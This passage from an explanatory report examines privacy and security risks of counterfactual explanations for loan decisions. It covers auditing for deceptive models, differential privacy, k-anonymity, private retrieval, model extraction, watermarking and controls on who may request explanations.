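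Outlier detection is a weak test of whether a lender is honest. ROAR's outlier scores ranged from 6.94 to 23.1 across the four data sets, so outlier detection would flag much of the advice from an honest lender that used ROAR. It would also probably miss the manipulated models described earlier, just as similar detectors missed most of the poisoned training records. Outlier detection and Laugel's test for unjustified counterfactuals are more useful for finding unrealistic advice.

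A detector that looks for adversarial examples just past the decision boundary would also flag legitimate counterfactuals. An auditor learns more by attacking the advice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, and reporting how small a change makes it fail. A lender that generates many counterfactuals can also use the interval test to show only the certified ones.

Cryptography could also help check whether the lender used the model and method it declared. The lender would publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it. Each letter would come with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a calculation without seeing the secret data behind it. None of the studies described here tests such a proof on counterfactuals.

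If the proof also fixed the applicant's real record as the starting point, it would stop a lender from secretly shifting the records of customers it favours. But a model trained to deceive the auditor would still pass, because the lender would be using the model it declared. The lender could also withhold inconvenient counterfactuals unless the proof covered how it chose which one to show.

Few of these checks have been tested against an attacker who knew about them. Slack and colleagues did train new deceptive models against searches with noisy starting points, and the hidden shift then barely helped. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues aimed their attack at each piece of robust advice, but it could alter only the applicant's record, not the model. For the certificate and the exact solver, mathematical proof replaces such a test, provided the auditor has the real model and, for the certificate,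 the new parameters stay within the limit. In the studies described here, nobody trained a model to pass an outlier check or to deceive several search methods at once, so the success of these two checks is weak evidence that they would catch a model owner who had prepared for them.

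## Limiting what counterfactuals disclose

A lender that explains a refusal needs to protect the records used to train its model, the data of the person asking, and the model itself. A safeguard for one of these often does not protect the other two.

### Differential privacy

For people in the training data, the strongest guarantee comes from differential privacy. Take two data sets, *d* and *d′*, that differ by one record. A randomised procedure M, such as training a model with added noise, is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

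P(M(*d*) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(*d′*) ∈ S)

Either data set can play the part of *d*, so no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. Someone who sees the result can therefore raise her odds that the person is in the data by at most that factor. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that a man's record is in an HIV registry. The privacy budget ε limits how sure she could become:

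| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Her highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

For neural networks, developers usually limit how far any one record can move the model at each training step and add noise. The resulting guarantee is slightly weaker because it includes a small extra allowance, δ. Ezzeddine and colleagues set δ to 0.00001 in their 2026 experiments.

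Differential privacy also has a post-processing property, so anything computed from an ε-differentially private result without going back to the data is ε-differentially private too. Suppose the invented lender trains its rule, 3*a* + 4*b* ≥ 10, with differential privacy. The counterfactual (1.2, 1.6) depends only on that rule and the applicant's own record, so the same guarantee holds however many applicants receive counterfactuals.

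The privacy guarantee no longer covers the explanation if the method also uses raw training records, as NICE, FACE and prototype methods do. The same applies to methods that use a generative model, unless the lender trains that model privately too, in which case the two privacy budgets add up. Wachter's preferred distance also uses a statistic from the data, the median absolute deviation, which the lender would have to compute privately.

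### Why counterfactuals helped attackers despite private training

The post-processing rule didn't cover the counterfactuals in the 2026 membership tests by Ezzeddine and colleagues, because NICE built them from raw records.

The test with the largest increase, on the brain-activity data, also had a large privacy budget (ε = 3). At that setting, the guarantee would allow an attacker to be right up to 95% of the time when half the tested people are members. An attack can therefore improve from 27% to 79%, as this one did, without breaking the guarantee, even if the counterfactuals come from the private model alone. Post-processing does not raise the limit, but an attacker who was far below it may still get closer. A better test would use counterfactuals computed only from the private model, with ε at 1 or less.

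Smaller privacy budgets can make the model much less accurate. In tests by Ezzeddine and colleagues, private training at ε = 1 lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points for the brain-activity model and by 60 points for the Wi-Fi model.

### Two private recourse methods

Huang and colleagues proposed two ways to give private recourse from a logistic regression. The first trains the model with differential privacy and computes counterfactuals from it in the usual way, so the post-processing rule applies. But it ruined the models' accuracy on new records:

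| Training | Home equity loans (HELOC) | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 94% |
| Private, ε = 1 | 56% | 50% |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 53% | 48% |

A model that classifies 53% of loans correctly can leak little information, but its counterfactuals aren't worth following. At ε = 1, the brain-activity network (about 6,700 training records) lost much less accuracy than the loan model (5,000 records), so the loss depends heavily on the data and the training method.

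The second method, Laplace Recourse, leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to each explanation. It takes the model's predicted probability for the applicant, adds random noise with a scale of 1/ε, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. It converts this noisy probability into a score and uses it to calculate how far she would have to move to reach approval.

With both methods, the membership attacks had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on members and non-members) of about 50% in nearly all tests, which is no better than guessing. The paper compares this favourably with theoretical limits of 69.7% for ε = 0.5 and 81.6% for ε = 1, but a weak attack would also stay below them. Both methods generally reduced the attacks' success, though attacks on artificial data with thousands of features remained hard to prevent.

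Huang and colleagues consider Laplace Recourse the more promising method because it doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Its advice is a bigger problem. A probability lies between 0 and 1, while the noise at ε = 0.5 has a scale of 2. For an applicant with a predicted probability of 20%, when approval requires 50%, the published steps give these results:

| Noisy probability | How often | Resulting advice |
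|---|---|---|
| 0, after the correction | 45% | An infinite change, unless the software substitutes a large number |
| Between 0 and 20% | 5% | Valid, but goes further than necessary |
| Between 20% and 50% | 7% | Stops short of approval |
| Above 50% | 43% | Moves her away from approval |

The applicant would therefore get usable advice about one time in 20. The paper evaluates the advice by comparing the distribution of distances with the original distribution, which doesn't measure whether each person's advice works. It reports that the distances become more realistic at ε = 5, 10 and 20. Even at ε = 20, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, about half of this applicant's advice would still not go far enough.

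The privacy claim also has a gap, because the last step multiplies the noisy distance by the model's real weights, which come from the raw data without any noise. The post-processing rule doesn't cover this step, because it uses unprotected information. For the invented lender, every recommended change would be a multiple of (3, 4), so a single explanation reveals the ratio of the weights. Each explanation also uses fresh noise, so someone who requests many for the same record can average the noise away. The privacy budgets of those explanations add up, whereas a privately trained model uses its budget only once, during training.

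Another approach could suit methods that need a path through real cases. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano, 2024) reports that Pentyala and colleagues group the records with differentially private clustering and build the path through the group centres. Applicants then see typical profiles instead of other customers' records.

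### Hiding a customer among others

A lender that wants to show real cases can also make them less specific. Goethals and colleagues proposed k-anonymous counterfactuals as a defence against the linkage attack. A description is k-anonymous if at least *k* people in the data share its identifying details.

In the earlier example, a counterfactual revealed that Ana Reyes, aged 46, earned £38,000. Suppose Maria Holt, aged 51 and living in the same district, is also a customer. If the lender replaces "46" with "45 to 54", the description fits both women and is 2-anonymous, so the applicant can no longer tell which of them earns £38,000.

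But the description covers ages 45 to 54, while the model approved a 46-year-old. If it would approve the same finances at ages 45 to 51 and refuse them at 52 to 54, the description is right for seven of the ten ages. A 53-year-old applicant could match it and still be refused. Because one description covers many possible cases, Goethals and colleagues introduced a measure called pureness to assess the validity of such explanations.

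One study found that making only the explanations k-anonymous gave better explanations than making the whole data set k-anonymous first. This makes sense because the lender needs to blur only the records it shows. However, *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* tested counterfactuals from several methods after making them 2-anonymous, and found that this usually improved protection but greatly reduced validity. The paper's own method, L2C, gives ranges instead of exact values from the start. Its counterfactuals for a logistic regression on German Credit were all valid before being made 2-anonymous, so ranges can be valid if the method checks them against the model.

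k-anonymity is also a weaker promise than differential privacy. If Ana and Maria have both missed a payment, the applicant learns this about Ana without knowing which record she is looking at. Two explanations can also undo each other. Suppose another applicant receives the same income and payment history with the age range "40 to 49". If the two applicants compare letters and realise that they describe the same customer, she must be between 45 and 49, and only Ana fits.

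### Protecting the person who asks

None of these methods protects the applicant's own record. She wasn't in the training data, so the guarantees of private training don't cover her. The nearest counterfactual often changes only one or two of her features, so anyone who intercepts it can read most of her record from the unchanged ones. *SoK*, the 2026 review by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, describes the same problem with feature-importance reports, which attackers have used to reconstruct the inputs of people who were never in the training data.

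A person who is only considering an application may not want to show the lender any of her data. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) describes a way for her to find the nearest approved record without doing so. The approved records are stored on several servers, and no single server learns anything about her data or which record she retrieves.

In a simplified version with two servers, suppose an applicant has savings of 7. She picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 31, and sends it to the first server. She sends 76 to the second, because 31 + 76 = 107, which ends in 07. Each server receives only a random number. For an approved customer with savings of 9, each server multiplies its number by 9 and returns the last two digits, which are 79 and 84. These add up to 163, whose last two digits, 63, equal 7 × 9. One server also returns 9², or 81. She can then calculate the squared distance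 to that customer, 7² − 2 × 63 + 81 = 4, and repeat this for other approved customers to find the nearest.

In this version the user also learns her distance from every approved customer. The researchers accept some such leakage and design their schemes to reduce it while keeping the user's privacy perfect. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features* (2024) lets her keep certain features, such as age, fixed without revealing which ones. *What If, But Privately* (2025) extends the approach with guarantees that hold regardless of the servers' computing power.

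Neither server can recover an applicant's savings alone, but a lender that ran both could do so by adding the numbers they receive, so an independent party would have to run one. The method also leaves approved customers worse off than before, because it gives their real records to an anonymous user. And because the lender can't see what people submit, it can't check for suspicious patterns, which is one of the main defences against copying the model.

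A refused applicant gains little from hiding her data from the lender, which has already used it to make the decision. She has a much greater need for her explanation to be stored securely.

### Protecting the model

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model, but private training is designed to preserve the decision rule, which reflects patterns shared by thousands of records. Even if the invented lender had trained its model privately, its Euclidean counterfactual would still reveal the whole boundary to anyone who knew that the model was linear. *SoK* therefore warns that an attacker can copy a differentially private model like any other.

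Noise can still make copying harder in practice. In their 2024 study, Ezzeddine and colleagues trained a neural network to generate counterfactuals, and added noise and limits on each record's influence during its training. They then attacked the service with up to 1,000 random inputs, training a copy to imitate the original's probabilities as well as its decisions. With ordinary counterfactuals, 50 queries gave 82% agreement with the original on Give Me Some Credit. The table compares the other two conditions, as the number of queries grew:

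| Data set | Agreement without counterfactuals | Agreement with private counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 57–79% | 60–83% |
| Credit card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% |
| California house prices | 59–75% | 59–68% |

The private counterfactuals helped the attacker little, and on the house prices the attacker did worse with them than with no counterfactuals. But agreement is hard to interpret on Give Me Some Credit, where about 93% of the people are good borrowers. Unless the researchers balanced the test records, a copy that approved everyone would probably score higher than every figure in that row.

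The protection may also come from making the explanations useless. On Give Me Some Credit, ordinary counterfactuals raised the probability of the wanted class by an average of 0.24, while private ones raised it by only 0.12 and were no more realistic than the random inputs they started from. Ezzeddine and colleagues regard this lack of realism as a benefit, because an attacker who submits nonsense should get nothing realistic back. They measured explanation quality only on random inputs, so the results don't establish what a real applicant would receive.

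The study doesn't report a value of ε, so readers can't judge how strong its guarantee is. The generator also learned from a classifier and a second network, both trained on the raw data, apparently without noise. By the post-processing rule, adding noise only while training the generator can't make the whole system private.

Watermarking is meant to help a model's owner prove copying after it happens, not prevent it. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) introduces CFMark, which makes small changes to the counterfactuals so that a model trained on them behaves in a detectable way. It chooses the changes by solving two nested optimisation problems, because their effect depends on how the copy learns. The owner then tests a suspect model with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between matched results is larger than chance would explain. For example, if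 a suspect model scores 200 watermarked inputs 0.04 higher on average than their unmarked versions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, then *t* is 2.8, which would be rare for an independent model.

The paper reports reliable detection with little loss in explanation quality, but the owner has to find a copy before testing it. Aïvodji and colleagues note that watermarks are useful when the attacker offers the copy to the public. The owner would never get to test a copy that someone uses privately to plan a single fraudulent application.

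### Which routes the controls close

The remaining controls decide who can get an explanation and how often. *SoK* identifies five ways in which an attacker can obtain one, called acquisition paths, and each needs different controls:

| Acquisition path | Example in lending | Controls that help | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service gives it to the attacker | She applies and receives a counterfactual | Identity checks, query limits, less detailed explanations | Attacks that need few queries or use several accounts |
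| The attacker works it out from predictions | She varies an application until the decision changes | Limits on predictions too | Slower copying |
| Someone else's explanation reaches her | She steals letters, or applicants share them | Encryption, access controls, early deletion | Sharing by the people who received them |
| She has inside access | An employee uses training or debugging tools | Restricted roles and audit logs | Misuse by people who need the access |
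| The owner publishes a simplified model | The lender releases a summary of its rules | Privacy tests before release | Anything the tests missed, permanently |

Limits on the number of requests work only for the first two paths, and not very well. Many honest customers make only a few requests, and the best attacks need only a few too. A lender with a linear model of 20 features could reveal all of it in 21 counterfactuals. If the lender allowed five per account, an attacker would need five accounts. Even the 400 queries that Dissanayake and Dutta used to copy small neural networks would take only 80 accounts.

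Some systems look for unusual patterns in the queries instead of counting them. Aïvodji and colleagues describe this monitoring as the usual defence against accurate copying. But *SoK* points out that an attack with few queries can look like ordinary use, and that splitting it between accounts hides the pattern.

Identity checks are more useful because they make each extra account harder to open. But they don't stop real applicants from pooling their letters, and they offer no protection once the letters are in circulation. The membership attack by Babaei and colleagues needed only a collection of counterfactuals, not access to the model, so no limit on queries could have stopped it.

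Less detailed answers make a model harder to copy, at least at first. Suppose the invented lender rounds its savings advice up to a whole unit. It tells the applicant at (0, 0) to save 3 instead of 2.5. Saving 3 will still get her the loan, but it is 20% more than necessary. An observer now knows only that the threshold is between 2 and 3, and would need seven more applications to find it to within 0.01. Rounding down to 2 would protect the model equally well, but the lender would refuse her if she followed the advice.

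Several rounded answers together reveal more than one does. Two applicants with no savings and incomes of 0.6 and 0.7 have exact savings thresholds of 2.05 and 1.975, so they would be told to save 3 and 2, rounded up. Someone who saw both answers would know that the boundary crosses savings of 2 between those two incomes.

Adding noise or removing detail has worked for other kinds of explanation. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reduced membership leakage from image explanations by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Those explanations score how much each part of an image mattered and can still be informative when the scores are slightly wrong, but a counterfactual with a small error may fall on the refused side of the boundary. The results also don't carry over to other attacks. *SoK* cites a study in which altering image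 explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point.

Protecting one output can leave another exposed. *SoK* describes a defence that disguises a model's confidence scores to prevent membership inference. Attacks that also used feature-importance explanations still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. A lender should therefore test its predictions and explanations together, because an attacker would use both.

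### What the applicant is still owed

An explanation must reveal something about the model to inform the applicant. The Court of Justice suggested telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, and "save more" doesn't say how much. Rounded advice can meet that standard if it is valid. Laplace Recourse with a strict privacy budget probably can't, because the lender would knowingly send most people advice that doesn't work.

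The easiest protection to justify is to stop building explanations from other customers' records. This removes the linkage risk and does the applicant little harm, provided the lender has another way to check that the advice is realistic. Private training is harder to justify when it makes the model much less accurate, because protecting other people's privacy then means refusing some applicants whom an accurate model would have approved. For a disease registry, such a loss of accuracy may be a reason not to offer the model to outsiders at all.

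Giving people different access according to their role can reduce the conflict over trade secrets. An applicant needs a few valid options for her own case, and a loan officer needs the explanations for the files she handles. Giving every applicant access to the model itself would expose the lender's trade secrets. An auditor does need the model, under a duty of confidentiality, to look for counterfactuals that the lender left out. If the auditor saw only what applicants see, the lender could hide discrimination.

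Lenders can disclose much less through open eligibility checkers than in refusal letters. The legal duties apply to decisions about a particular person, and the lender has made no decision about an anonymous visitor who types in 400 invented incomes. A lender could give that visitor a rough answer and keep exact counterfactuals for applicants who have proved their identity.
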